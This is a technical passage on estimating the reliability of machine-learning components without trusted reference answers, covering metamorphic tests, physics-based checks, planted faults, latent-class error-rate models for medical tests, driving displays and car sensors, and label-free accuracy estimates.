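Another relation is that the network should still detect everything it detected before when the tester pastes a parked car into an empty part of the image. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) states the same rule for lesions in a medical image as detect(I) ⊆ detect(I′), where I′ is image I with an independent region added.

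Test results are harder to interpret when the test changes the weather. *DeepRoad* (2018) used a generative network to change the weather in driving scenes and found thousands of inconsistent behaviours in three driving models. But a network that adds snow may also move the kerb, in which case the steering should change. The number of inconsistent behaviours also does not measure what share of the models' faults the test would find.

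### Physical limits and conservation laws

Some outputs cannot be correct, whatever the input was. *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem* (Guerriero, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that fails a test if its proximity alarm is on while it is moving faster than 0.1 km/h. A correct rule of this kind never rejects a correct output, but it misses failures that don't break the rule. A similar rule can check a system that tracks other cars. If a car's estimated speed jumps from 20 to 30 m/s in a tenth of a second, the implied acceleration is 100 m/s², about ten times what ordinary tyres allow.

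Even simple rules need checking on cases with known answers. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Guerriero placed 5 to 9 in one group and wrote a rule that fails any answer of 5 or below for that group. As printed, the rule rejects every correctly read 5. He also used rules that software had inferred from training data and the network's past mistakes. Together, the rules gave an estimate of about 92% for the network's reliability, compared with a true value of 96%. A majority vote of three networks gave an estimate of 98.6%.

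In radiotherapy, conservation of energy means that the patient cannot absorb more energy than the beam brings in. The absorbed energy is calculated by multiplying the dose in each small volume by its mass and adding up the results. Comparing the two energies is a useful check on a network that predicts dose directly, but not on a synthetic CT, because a conventional dose calculation conserves energy even when the density map is wrong. The hospital needs limits on the map itself. For example, no value should be far below −1000 Hounsfield units, and urine in the bladder should be close to 0.

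A limit on the input can also catch a fault before any relation is tested. Wu and colleagues reversed the sign of every blood pressure reading in their training and test data, and report that this lowered the violation rate by 31 to 67 percentage points. The rate fell to zero only because a plausibility filter had rejected all 61 patients for having negative blood pressure. The filter exposed the fault, so the experiment does not measure how often the relation would detect it.

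### Recomputing the measured signal

Some components reconstruct an image from a measurement whose physics is known, such as a fast MRI scan that records only part of the usual signal. The measurement is y = f(x) + e, where x is the true image, f models the scanner's physics and e is the noise. The tester applies f to the component's output and compares the result with y. If f is accurate, a mismatch larger than the noise reveals an error.

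In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) planted errors that show what this check misses. They degraded 1,450 brain MRI slices to resemble scans from a cheaper, weaker scanner, then generated three reconstructions of each: a normal one, one with false details that contradict the degraded scan, and one with false details that fit it. The table gives the mean squared differences in the altered regions.

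| Reconstruction | Mismatch with the measurement | Error against the true image |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| False details that contradict the measurement | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| False details that fit the measurement | 0.003 | 0.041 |

The check catches false details that contradict the measurement, but it gives a better score to false details that fit the measurement than to a normal reconstruction. Two experts who tried to tell altered images from normal ones were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers kept only images that met their definition of one of the two errors, so the experiment does not show how often either error occurs in practice.

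Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, explain why better training cannot remove all such errors. If two different realistic images fit the same measurement, any output must differ from at least one of them by at least half the distance between them. They also propose a way to test a suspect detail when f is known and linear. Suppose a reconstruction shows a cyst. The tester takes healthy tissue from another image, finds how it differs from the cyst, and blends in over the cyst only the part of that difference that f does not register. The new image fits the measurement about as well as the old one. If it looks realistic and the cyst has gone, the scan is not enough to tell whether the cyst exists.

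The tester can also feed the recomputed signal back into the network and repeat the cycle. *Cycle Consistency-based Uncertainty Quantification of Neural Networks in Inverse Imaging Problems* (2023) uses the differences between cycles to flag bad outputs, but warns that this may miss errors in photorealistic images.

None of this transfers directly to synthetic CT, because density does not determine the MRI signal. One substitute for the physics is a second network that turns the output back into the input. *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a network that colours microscope images of unstained tissue as if a laboratory had stained them. A second network reverses the process, and a classifier examines the images from five round trips. The classifier sorted about 2,100 kidney images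 into acceptable and unacceptable with 99.8% accuracy, and rejected realistic errors that pathologists had missed. But the unacceptable images came from networks whose training had been stopped early, so the classifier may have learned to recognise a badly trained network. However, it also rejected images from an overfitted network, a kind of failure absent from its training. Neither test measured how well it finds the occasional bad image from a good network, which is mostly what a hospital would need.

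A new measurement can also substitute for a trusted reference. *A Review of the Australian MRI Linac Program* describes checking synthetic CTs with a panel that records the radiation leaving the patient during treatment. Staff use the synthetic CT to calculate what the panel should record, then compare that with the actual reading. The physics is well understood and the signal depends directly on density, but the result is available only once treatment has begun.

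### A fault that passes every relation

Suppose a synthetic CT network produces the right anatomy but makes every density 3% too high. Let h be the correct network, T a shift of the MRI and S the same shift of the density map, so that h(Tx) = S h(x). The faulty network is g(x) = 1.03 h(x), and therefore

g(Tx) = 1.03 h(Tx) = 1.03 S h(x) = S g(x).

The faulty network passes the shift test exactly, and it would pass a rotation test for the same reason. It also passes a smoothness test, which limits how much a small change in the input may change the output, unless the correct network was already within 3% of the limit. Testing more patients or more shifts would not reveal the fault, because the factor of 1.03 cancels in every comparison.

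The dose is still wrong. For a pelvic tumour behind 20 cm of tissue, the planning software treats the tissue as 20.6 cm thick. If each centimetre of water weakens the beam by about 4%, the software predicts a dose about 2.4% too low, so the planner raises the beam output and the tumour gets about 2.4% too much. Passing the shift test shows only that the network has no position-dependent fault for the patients and shifts tested.

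To find the 3% error, the hospital needs a check tied to an absolute value. The error would make urine appear at about 30 Hounsfield units instead of close to 0. For a patient 40 cm wide, the panel behind them would record about 5% more radiation than the software predicted.

### Planting faults to measure a check

Before relying on any of these checks, a tester can plant known faults and count how many the check finds, a method called mutation testing. *Testing Deep Learning Models* reports that in one earlier study, metamorphic relations for image classifiers found 71% of implementation bugs on average. Those bugs were programming mistakes, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the relations find errors that a correctly programmed network learns from poor data.

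Newer tools also alter the training data. *MuFF* (2025) describes one, DeepCrime, which has 35 ways of planting faults, all derived from faults in real systems. Retraining a network changes its behaviour slightly even without a planted fault, so testers have to train several copies with the fault and several without, which takes a lot of computing. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) counts a fault as exposed if the difference between the two groups has a p-value below 0.05 and is more than negligible in size.

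To evaluate a check, developers have to introduce a fault at a stage where the check could detect it. A shift test compares two runs of the network, so editing one finished image would not be a fair way to evaluate the test. Developers could instead misalign the training pairs by 1, 2, 4 and 8 mm, retrain the network each time and see at what misalignment violations become more common. A hospital that buys the software usually cannot retrain it and would have to ask the vendor for these results.

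For checks on a single output, the hospital can introduce faults deliberately. Suppose it has stored panel measurements from past patients, and for good synthetic CTs the measured and predicted signals differ randomly with a standard deviation of 1%. Staff alter the densities in the synthetic CTs to shift the predicted signal by a known amount, repeat the comparison, and plot the share of altered cases flagged against the size of the shift. If the random differences are normally distributed, the curve passes through these points.

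| Planted error in the signal | Flagged with a tolerance of 2% | Flagged with a tolerance of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 13% |
| 1% | 16% | 31% |
| 2% | 50% | 69% |
| 3% | 84% | 93% |
| 4% | 98% | 99% |

The hospital should read the curve at the smallest error that would matter clinically. If that is 2%, the check misses half of those errors at the wider tolerance, however well it finds errors of 4%. At the stricter tolerance, it finds more of them but flags 13% of good cases. Kc, Zeng and colleagues describe the same trade-off in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) for their tool, which finds false structures by comparing small patches of an image with a reference.

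Each point on the curve also needs enough planted faults. Finding 27 of 30 supports a sensitivity of only 76% at 95% confidence.

The result applies only to faults like the planted ones. A fault that changes every density by the same percentage is easy to plant, but real errors may involve a single bone or an air pocket that the beam barely crosses. Staff should therefore draw separate curves for different kinds and locations of error, starting with faults that other hospitals have reported, such as a skull shown as closed over a surgical opening.

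## Estimating error rates from several imperfect sources

Planted faults do not show how often a check misses the faults that occur in practice. If several imperfect sources have judged the same cases, a hospital can sometimes estimate each source's error rates from how they agree and disagree. A latent-class model does this by treating the true state of each case as unobserved, so no source has to be assumed correct. The need is common in medicine. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard, the medical term for a trusted reference.

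### Two tuberculosis tests in two populations

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. It uses results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States, where the disease was rare, and 1,322 people in a study at a Missouri sanatorium, where it was common.

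The two tests sort each population into four groups: positive on both, Mantoux only, Tine only, or neither. The four shares add up to 100%, so one population supplies three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns (the prevalence of the disease and the sensitivity and specificity of each test), so many combinations of error rates fit the data equally well. If the tests disagree on 5% of people, for example, all of the disagreement could come from errors in either test.

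A second population adds three more numbers but only one more unknown, its own prevalence, provided that the tests are equally accurate in both populations. That makes six numbers for six unknowns. The method also requires the two prevalences to differ. When few people are ill, nearly every disagreement between the tests is a false positive, but missed cases account for more of the disagreement when most people are ill.

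Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of people in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium had tuberculosis. They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of people with the disease and the Tine test 3.1%, with false positive rates of 0.7% and 1.6% respectively. They compared these miss rates with those in 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. The tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of these patients, differences within the margin of error.

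This check is encouraging but limited. All 362 patients were ill, so they provide no evidence about false positives, and they came from the same sanatorium study as the second population. Hui and Walter also assumed that the two tests err independently given a patient's true state. They considered this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of theirs were skin tests, so a patient whose skin doesn't react to tuberculin would probably test negative on both.

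*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists another assumption of the method, that each test is equally accurate in all populations. This assumption may also fail here if people in a sanatorium have more advanced disease that is easier to detect. A hospital evaluating two checks on synthetic CTs could compare patients with and without earlier brain surgery, since faults are probably more common after surgery. But the checks may also be worse at finding faults in altered anatomy, and then their sensitivity would differ between the two groups.

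### Three sources in one population

A third source makes the second population unnecessary. Suppose three sources each classify a synthetic CT as faulty (1) or good (0). Let π be the share of faulty images, and let Se_k and Sp_k be the sensitivity and specificity of source k. The probability of a particular pattern of answers is

P(s₁, s₂, s₃) = π ∏ Se_k^(s_k) (1 − Se_k)^(1 − s_k) + (1 − π) ∏ (1 − Sp_k)^(s_k) Sp_k^(1 − s_k),

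where both products run over the three sources. The part before the plus sign covers faulty images and the part after it covers good ones. For example, the probability that sources 1 and 2 flag an image and source 3 passes it is π·Se₁·Se₂·(1 − Se₃) + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)·Sp₃. Multiplying the probabilities in this way is valid only if the sources err independently among faulty images and among good ones. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

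The log-likelihood is the sum of n(s)·ln P(s) over all patterns, where n(s) is the number of cases with pattern s. Software searches for the values that maximise this sum. The usual algorithm starts from a guess at the error rates and calculates each case's probability of being faulty. It then recalculates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the values settle.

Three yes/no sources can produce eight patterns of answers. The proportions of cases showing each pattern sum to one, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the prevalence. The equations have two solutions, because swapping the labels "faulty" and "good" gives the same probabilities. The tester discards the solution in which the sources do worse than guessing.

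With three sources, the model has as many unknowns as observations, so it can reproduce the data even when its assumptions are false. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) recommends more than three sources for this reason. Four sources give 15 observations for 9 unknowns, enough to test the fit. A poor fit is evidence of shared errors, but the sources may share errors even when the fit is good. For example, if none of four checks can detect an implant, their agreement on patients with implants will look like agreement on good images.

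### What agreement measures

The reason the method works, and the way it fails, both follow from a short formula. Let J be a source's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. J is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for one that guesses. It also equals the difference between the probability that the source flags a faulty case and the probability that it flags a good one. If two sources err independently, their answers vary together only because both depend on the true state, which has variance π(1 − π). Their covariance is therefore

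cov(s₁, s₂) = π(1 − π) J₁ J₂.

Three sources give three covariances, from which the tester can isolate each J:

J₁² = cov(s₁, s₂) · cov(s₁, s₃) / [π(1 − π) · cov(s₂, s₃)].

Suppose a hospital knows that 10% of its synthetic CTs are faulty. It has two software checks that both use the MRI. Check 1 has a sensitivity of 90% and check 2 has a sensitivity of 80%. Both have a specificity of 95%, so J₁ = 0.85 and J₂ = 0.75. The third source is a cone-beam CT with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, so J₃ = 0.65. If all errors are independent, the covariance of the two software checks is 0.09 × 0.85 × 0.75, or about 0.057.

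Suppose the software checks share some false alarms, which add 0.01 to that covariance. This takes only one extra joint false alarm in about 90 good images, equivalent to a correlation of 0.23 between their false alarms. Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher error correlations between networks trained on the same data. The covariance rises by a factor of 1.17. The shared errors therefore raise the estimates of J₁ and J₂ by the square root of that factor, to 0.92 and 0.81, and lower the estimate for the cone-beam CT, the only independent source, by about 8%, to 0.60.

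The hospital would rarely know the prevalence. If it fits the full model and estimates the prevalence too, the error takes a different form.

| | True value | Covariances only, prevalence known | Full model, prevalence estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| J of software check 1 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| J of software check 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| J of cone-beam CT | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Prevalence | 10% | 10% | 11.5% |

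The full model treats most of the shared false alarms as real faults that the cone-beam CT missed, so it estimates the CT's sensitivity at 61% instead of 70%. These wrong estimates reproduce the share of every pattern exactly, so no test of fit could reveal them. If the hospital knew the prevalence from another source, it would have one degree of freedom left to test the fit, and a large enough sample could show that the model conflicts with the data.

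Shared misses are more dangerous. Suppose the software checks share no false alarms, but check 2 misses every fault that check 1 misses. The model then treats those faults as good images, so it estimates the sensitivity of check 1 at about 100% instead of 90%, and of check 2 at 89% instead of 80%. When the cone-beam CT flags one of the missed faults, the model counts the flag as a false alarm.

The method is also most fragile when faults are rare, as they should be in a safety-critical system. If 1% of images are faulty, real faults contribute only 0.006 to the covariance between the software checks, while the same rate of shared false alarms contributes 0.011. Most of the agreement then comes from shared mistakes, and collecting more images doesn't change that.

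### A lane-keeping display

Cars with lane-keeping assistance show the driver whether they detect the lane markings. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, used a latent-class model to estimate how often this display is right. They analysed 39,800 seconds of real driving from a collection of difficult drives, in 13 vehicle models from three manufacturers. No label records whether the markings were perceivable in a given second.

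The study compared three signals. The first was the display, which could read "detected" or "not detected". The second was the lane-line confidence recorded by a separate windshield camera running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Confidence below 0.5 counted as low. The third was the driver's steering, which counted as a response if its torque exceeded that vehicle's 95th percentile within the next three seconds. The model estimated that the lane markings were hard to perceive in 13% of seconds.

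| Signal | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Display reads "not detected" | 47% (34–62%) | 84% |
| Third-party confidence is low | 80% (59–100%) | 99% |
| Driver steers hard | 29% (25–36%) | 94% |

The display's estimated sensitivity was 46% for Toyota, 44% for Hyundai and 79% for Honda, which had only one model in the data. Yang and colleagues also counted periods of at least two seconds in which the third-party confidence stayed low. The display never changed to "not detected" in half of these periods, though for Honda the figure was 10%. The Hyundai and Honda displays showed "not detected" more often on faded markings than on clear ones, but the Toyota display showed it less often.

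Yang and colleagues also examined "silent" seconds, in which the display read "detected" while the third-party confidence was low. These made up 216 seconds of each hour of driving. In 78% of them the driver was already steering, mostly through sharp turns. The rest, about 500 seconds in total, are more worrying because the driver was leaving the steering to the car. Over the next three seconds, the median standard deviation of the car's position in the lane was 12.2 cm, compared with 4.2 cm after seconds in which both systems indicated a visible lane and the driver was also not steering. Adjusting for speed, road curvature and vehicle model reduced the difference to 5.4 cm, an increase of about 60%. The car's position varied by more than 50 cm in 46% of these silent seconds and 6% of the comparison seconds. On straight roads the figures were 36% and 3%.

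Some of this movement may not be real, because the position came from the same third-party camera system, whose readings are noisier when its confidence is low. Low confidence is part of the definition of a silent second. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the difference is just as large on clear markings and in daylight. However, confidence was also low in those silent seconds, so noise could still account for some of the difference. They suggest repeating the measurement with high-precision positioning, which would settle the question.

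### Whether the lane signals err independently

The display and the third-party system each depend on a camera that looks at the same road, so low sun could mislead both. Yang and colleagues tested the effect by refitting the model with the correlation between the two signals' errors fixed at 25%, 50% and 100% of its maximum. The display's estimated sensitivity was 42%, 39% and 45%, compared with 47% under independence. Yang and colleagues call their main conclusion conservative because errors shared by these two signals make the display look better than it is.

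However, they did not test whether the third-party confidence and the driver's steering are dependent, and their results suggest a strong dependence. Sharp turns tend to lower the confidence and require hard steering. Hard steering followed 27% of silent seconds but only 6% of seconds in which both systems indicated a visible lane. Once Yang and colleagues accounted for how sharply the planned path turned, the odds ratio fell to 0.89, with a confidence interval that includes 1. The steering therefore provides little evidence about the lane markings. Without it, the model has two sources in one population, which is too few.

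This dependence can also bias the result in the opposite direction from the one they tested. In the synthetic CT example, errors shared by two sources lowered the estimate for the remaining one. Here the remaining source is the display, so its true sensitivity could be higher than 47%. The two biases may partly cancel, but their sizes are unknown, so calling the result "conservative" is too strong.

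It is also unclear what the model's hidden state represents. After adjustment for other conditions, none of the marking conditions had a statistically significant effect on the third-party confidence. Driving about 30 km/h faster reduced the odds of low confidence by 85%, and sharper curves raised them. The three signals may therefore share a response to slow, sharp turns as much as to poor markings. Refitting the model on straight roads alone would be a simple way to test this, but the study's four sensitivity analyses do not include it.

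These signals cannot credibly be treated as independent, so the 47% should not count as a measured sensitivity. A simpler count is more reliable because it does not assume independence. The display read "not detected" in 1,818 (45%) of the 4,054 seconds with low third-party confidence. This shows that the two systems often disagree, and that Honda's display agrees with the third-party system far more often than the other two makes' displays do. To determine which system is right, people would have to label some of the scenes, as Yang and colleagues propose.

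### Sensors on test cars

Researchers at Audi and the Technical University of Munich have tried a similar method on the sensors of self-driving cars and checked it against known answers. In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) define a region near the car that, at any moment, either contains an object or does not. With n sensors covering the region, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of detection. They write the probability of each pattern as a mixture of the two cases, as in the formula for synthetic CTs, and add parameters for errors that the sensors share. Bayesian estimation then gives each sensor's detection and false alarm rates. The method is attractive because ordinary cars could supply the data without reference equipment.

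In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) recovered the correct error rates from synthetic data as long as the model adequately described the errors the sources shared. They say the main difficulty is checking that description without a reference.

In practice, each sensor reports a list of objects, and different sensors place the same object in slightly different positions. In *Associating sensor data and reference truth labels*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2021) track the objects over time, group nearby reports from different sensors and convert the groups into yes/no answers. A mistake in this process can look like a sensor error. For example, if the software fails to match two sensors' reports of the same car, each sensor may appear to have missed an object.

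The most informative study is *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021), which used real recordings from an area that five sensors all covered. A high-resolution lidar and human labelling provided the ground truth. The estimated reliabilities were of the same order of magnitude as the true ones but did not match them exactly.

An estimated miss rate that is too low by a factor of three may be good enough for finding the weakest sensor, but it causes a large error in a safety calculation. Suppose the car accepts an object only if at least two of its three sensors detect it. If each sensor independently misses an object with small probability p, the system misses it with probability about 3p². If p is really three times the estimate, the system fails about nine times as often as the tester believes. The failure rate would be higher still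 if the sensors tended to miss the same objects.

The problem persisted in later work. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to data from Waymo, a self-driving car company. Some of the estimates were close, but the results were not robust to changes in the parameter settings, and a tester without true answers would not know which settings to trust.

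### Models that allow shared errors

A tester who doubts that the sources err independently can add their shared errors to the model as further unknowns. Each pair of sources then adds two parameters, one for shared errors on faulty cases and one for shared errors on good cases, so the number of unknowns rises quickly as sources are added.

| Sources | Independent observations | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns if every pair may share errors |
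|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |

With five sources, the data supply as many equations as there are unknowns, but several solutions may still fit almost equally well. With fewer sources, the tester has to make restrictive assumptions about the shared errors or supply prior beliefs about them, and the data provide only a limited check on those beliefs.

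A wrong restriction can be worse than assuming independence. In *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) simulated patients who each took five tests with known error rates. In one scenario with widely varying correlations between tests, the independence model's intervals for sensitivity contained the true value only 29% of the time with 3,000 patients.

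They also tried a latent trait model, which assumes each patient has a hidden characteristic that makes every test more or less likely to be positive. It has fewer parameters than a model with a separate correlation for each pair of tests, and medical researchers have used it more. In this scenario, its average error was larger than the independence model's. Its error was also larger with 3,000 patients than with 300, because the extra data gave a more precise estimate of the wrong structure. The model with separate correlations did best, particularly when the researchers set suitable constraints on the correlations in advance. With real data, the true values are unknown, so a tester can't use them to check which constraints are suitable.

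Real tests can share errors often enough to affect safety. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) examines two tests for the same disease. The odds of a positive result on one test were about 22 times higher if the other was positive among people without the disease, and about 61 times higher among people with it. If the tests were independent, at least one would flag an estimated 58% of people with the disease. Allowing for dependence lowered the estimate to 41%. A hospital that relies on either of two checks to raise an alarm could likewise overestimate its protection if it assumes the checks are independent.

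Another approach is to measure the cause of the shared errors. Egami and Shin, who work on language models that label texts for social science, assume that the models' errors are independent only among texts with similar features, such as length or difficulty. Two models may then both do badly on difficult texts without violating the assumption. They also advise using models from different families. A hospital could estimate error rates separately for patients with and without metal implants. This works only for causes that someone has thought of and recorded, and each group needs enough patients.

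The same issue arises in medical AI. The model that Stutz and colleagues used for skin conditions also assumed that the dermatologists err independently. Adding the classifier as another source would not fix this if it had learned from similar dermatologists' labels. A tissue sample would be a better addition because its errors have different causes.

### Continuous measurements

Many components produce a number instead of a yes or no. Researchers in medical imaging have a counterpart to the latent-class model for this case, called regression without truth. It assumes that each method's measurement is a straight-line function of the unknown true value θ plus random error:

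y_k = a_k θ + b_k + e_k.

Here a_k is the method's scale, b_k is its constant offset and e_k has standard deviation σ_k. Covariances between methods separate the random errors from the real variation between patients, as they do for yes/no sources. The covariances can't determine the offsets, since nobody knows the average true value. Regression without truth therefore also assumes a shape for the distribution of true values, and errors in that assumption carry over to the estimates. It then compares methods by σ_k/a_k, the random error after correcting for scale.

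The calculation is simpler if every method has the correct scale, so that all a_k equal 1. With three methods whose errors are independent,

σ₁² = ½ [Var(y₁ − y₂) + Var(y₁ − y₃) − Var(y₂ − y₃)].

Suppose a hospital calculates each patient's mean target dose three times, once from each of two networks' synthetic CTs and once from a cone-beam CT. Across patients, the difference between the two networks' doses has a standard deviation of 0.57%, and the difference between either network's dose and the cone-beam dose has a standard deviation of 1.28%. The formula gives σ₁² = ½ (0.32 + 1.64 − 1.64) = 0.16, so the first network appears to have a random error of 0.4%.

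The same data would arise if each network had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8% and their errors had a correlation of 0.75. The error they share cancels in the difference between them, which leaves half the true standard deviation. If errors are normally distributed with no offset, a standard deviation of 0.4% would put almost no patients over the 2% limit, but 0.8% would put about 1.2% of them over it, which violates a requirement that at most 1% may fail. A constant error common to all three methods, such as one from a wrong beam calibration in the planning software, would not show in the differences.

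Sometimes the measurement is continuous but the true state is yes or no. For example, a blood test may measure a concentration when the patient either has a disease or does not. Hall and Zhou describe fitting a mixture of two distributions, one for patients with the disease and one for patients without it, to results from several tests when each patient's true state is unknown. This avoids choosing a cut-off for each test, but the tester still has to consider whether the tests share errors.

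### Reporting the estimate

An error rate from such a model is only as reliable as the model's assumptions, so a report should state them in enough detail for a reader to challenge them. It should define the hidden state and list the inputs, training data and operating conditions that each pair of sources shares. It should also give the number of independent patients or drives and the count for each pattern of answers. Three yes/no sources produce only eight counts, which anyone could use to refit the model. Yang and colleagues cite a standard, STARD-BLCM, for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent-class models.

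The report also needs a sensitivity analysis that covers every pair of sources and treats shared misses and shared false alarms separately. The most useful result is the amount of shared error that would change the conclusion. For example, suppose the model estimates a software check's sensitivity at 95% and the hospital needs 85%. If a tenth of all faults escape both software checks for a common reason and the model counts them as good images, the true sensitivity is about 85.5%. The hospital then has to argue that such shared misses make up less than about a tenth of all faults.

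Finally, the hospital should obtain real answers for a subset of cases. It can learn most from cases where the sources suspected of sharing errors agree with each other but not with an independent source. In the example with shared false alarms, about 33 of every 1,000 images have an alarm from both software checks and none from the cone-beam CT. Under the independence model, 97% of these images would be faulty, but the true share is 65%. If the hospital compared 20 of them with real CTs, it would confirm about 13 faults on average, rather than the 19 the model predicts. In the example with shared misses, the hospital would check images that only the cone-beam CT flagged. The model predicts that almost none of these are faulty, but about 15% are.

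As with expert panels, the subset should also include a random sample of cases on which the sources agree, which here are the images that every source passed. Even if sixty such images contained no faults, the fault rate in that group could still be about 5%. Egami and Shin also describe methods that use a random sample of true labels to correct an estimate without any assumption about the sources' errors. If the hospital can obtain enough real CTs for these methods, it should use them instead of assuming that the sources' errors are independent.

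## Estimating accuracy from the component's own outputs

A hospital that cannot obtain real CTs and has no second source still has the component itself, and perhaps the labelled cases its developers tested it on. Several methods use these to predict a component's accuracy on new, unlabelled cases. Researchers published the basic methods between 2017 and 2022, mostly for classifiers, which choose among fixed answers and give each a probability. A synthetic CT network outputs densities without probabilities, so a hospital would need a substitute for the probabilities, such as the spread of the doses calculated from several retrained copies of the network.

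### Confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen answer. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of answers with 0.9 confidence are correct. Its accuracy then equals its mean confidence, which a tester can calculate without labels. Most networks are overconfident after training. Developers often correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on labelled cases.

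That constant may be wrong for new cases. Suppose a component is 95% accurate where its developers calibrated it, with a mean confidence of 0.95. At a new site its accuracy falls to 85%, but its mean confidence falls only to 0.93. The estimate therefore shows 2 points of the 10-point loss. In 1,000 cases the hospital would expect 70 errors and get 150. More unlabelled cases would only make the 0.93 figure more precise. If staff instead labelled 100 random cases, they would find about 15 errors, and the 95% interval (9% to 24%) would exclude the estimated error rate of 7%.

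*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the average with a confidence threshold. The tester finds the component's error rate on the old labelled cases, then sets the threshold so that the same share of all the old cases falls below it. The estimated error rate at the new site is the share of new cases below the threshold. In the example, the component gets 50 of 1,000 old cases wrong, so the threshold could be 0.70 if 50 of the 1,000 have confidence below that. If 120 of 1,000 new cases fall below 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 88%, which is closer to the true 85%.

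The threshold method works even if the confidence values are not accurate probabilities. It assumes only that the number of low-confidence cases changes in step with the number of errors. This assumption fails when the component makes new mistakes with high confidence, and the method then overestimates accuracy.

### Disagreement between retrained copies

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same network twice on the same data, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the images. They counted how often the two copies disagreed on unlabelled images. In one test on small photographs, copies with different starting weights were wrong on 33.7% of images on average and disagreed on 30.7%.

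The two rates are equal if the copies are calibrated as a group. Take a yes/no question and collect the cases to which a share q of all possible copies would answer "yes". Calibration means that "yes" is the correct answer for a share q of these cases. Two random copies disagree with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

A random copy disagrees with the correct answers at the same rate, because they contain the same mix of "yes" and "no".

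This proof also covers unfamiliar data, but only if the copies are calibrated on that data. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches after training them on one of these styles. When the networks had been pretrained on a large photograph collection, disagreement roughly matched error for all but three combinations of training and test style, one of which was training on photographs and testing on sketches. They acknowledge that checking calibration requires labels, which the method is meant to avoid. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) reports that calibration got worse as disagreement increased, and warns against circular arguments.

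The calibration assumption fails when copies share mistakes. If two copies with error rate e always give the same wrong answer when both fail, and their failures have correlation ρ, they disagree on 2(1 − ρ)e(1 − e) of cases. For small e, this disagreement rate equals e only if ρ is about 0.5. Gottschalk and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.71 for letter classifiers trained on the same data. At that correlation, the disagreement rate would be only a little more than half the error rate. If every copy of a synthetic CT network showed an intact skull where the patient's skull has an opening, the copies might not disagree.

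In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often pairs of networks agreed on old data and on new data. They applied a probit transformation, which converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, and plotted the new rates against the old. The points often lay on a straight line, and the networks' accuracies, plotted the same way, lay on nearly the same line. A tester can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates, which require no labels, and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on old data.

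For a newly collected version of one photograph test set, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. An accuracy of 95% on the original set has a probit of 1.645. The line converts this to 1.205, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 88.6% on the new set. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

When the agreement rates lay on a line, the estimates were off by at most 2 percentage points on average. The rates did not lie on a line for images of cancer tissue, but in such a case the tester can at least tell that the method does not apply. Even a straight line does not guarantee a good estimate, because the match between agreement and accuracy has been observed but not proved, and Baek and colleagues found it only for neural networks. A hospital that buys one product also has only one network, whereas they had at least 150 for most of their data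 sets.

### Testing an outline on old patients

For a network that outlines organs, a hospital wants to know whether the outline for one particular patient is right. Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, treated the new outline as if it were correct and tested whether it worked on patients whose correct outlines were known. The method has four steps:

1. The component outlines the organ on the new scan.
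2. Software builds a second segmentation model from that scan and outline alone.
3. The second model outlines the organ on old scans that experts have already outlined.
4. The tester scores each result against the expert's outline and takes the best score as the estimate for the new patient.

The score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlapping volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. The tester uses the best score because a model built from one patient works only on similar patients.

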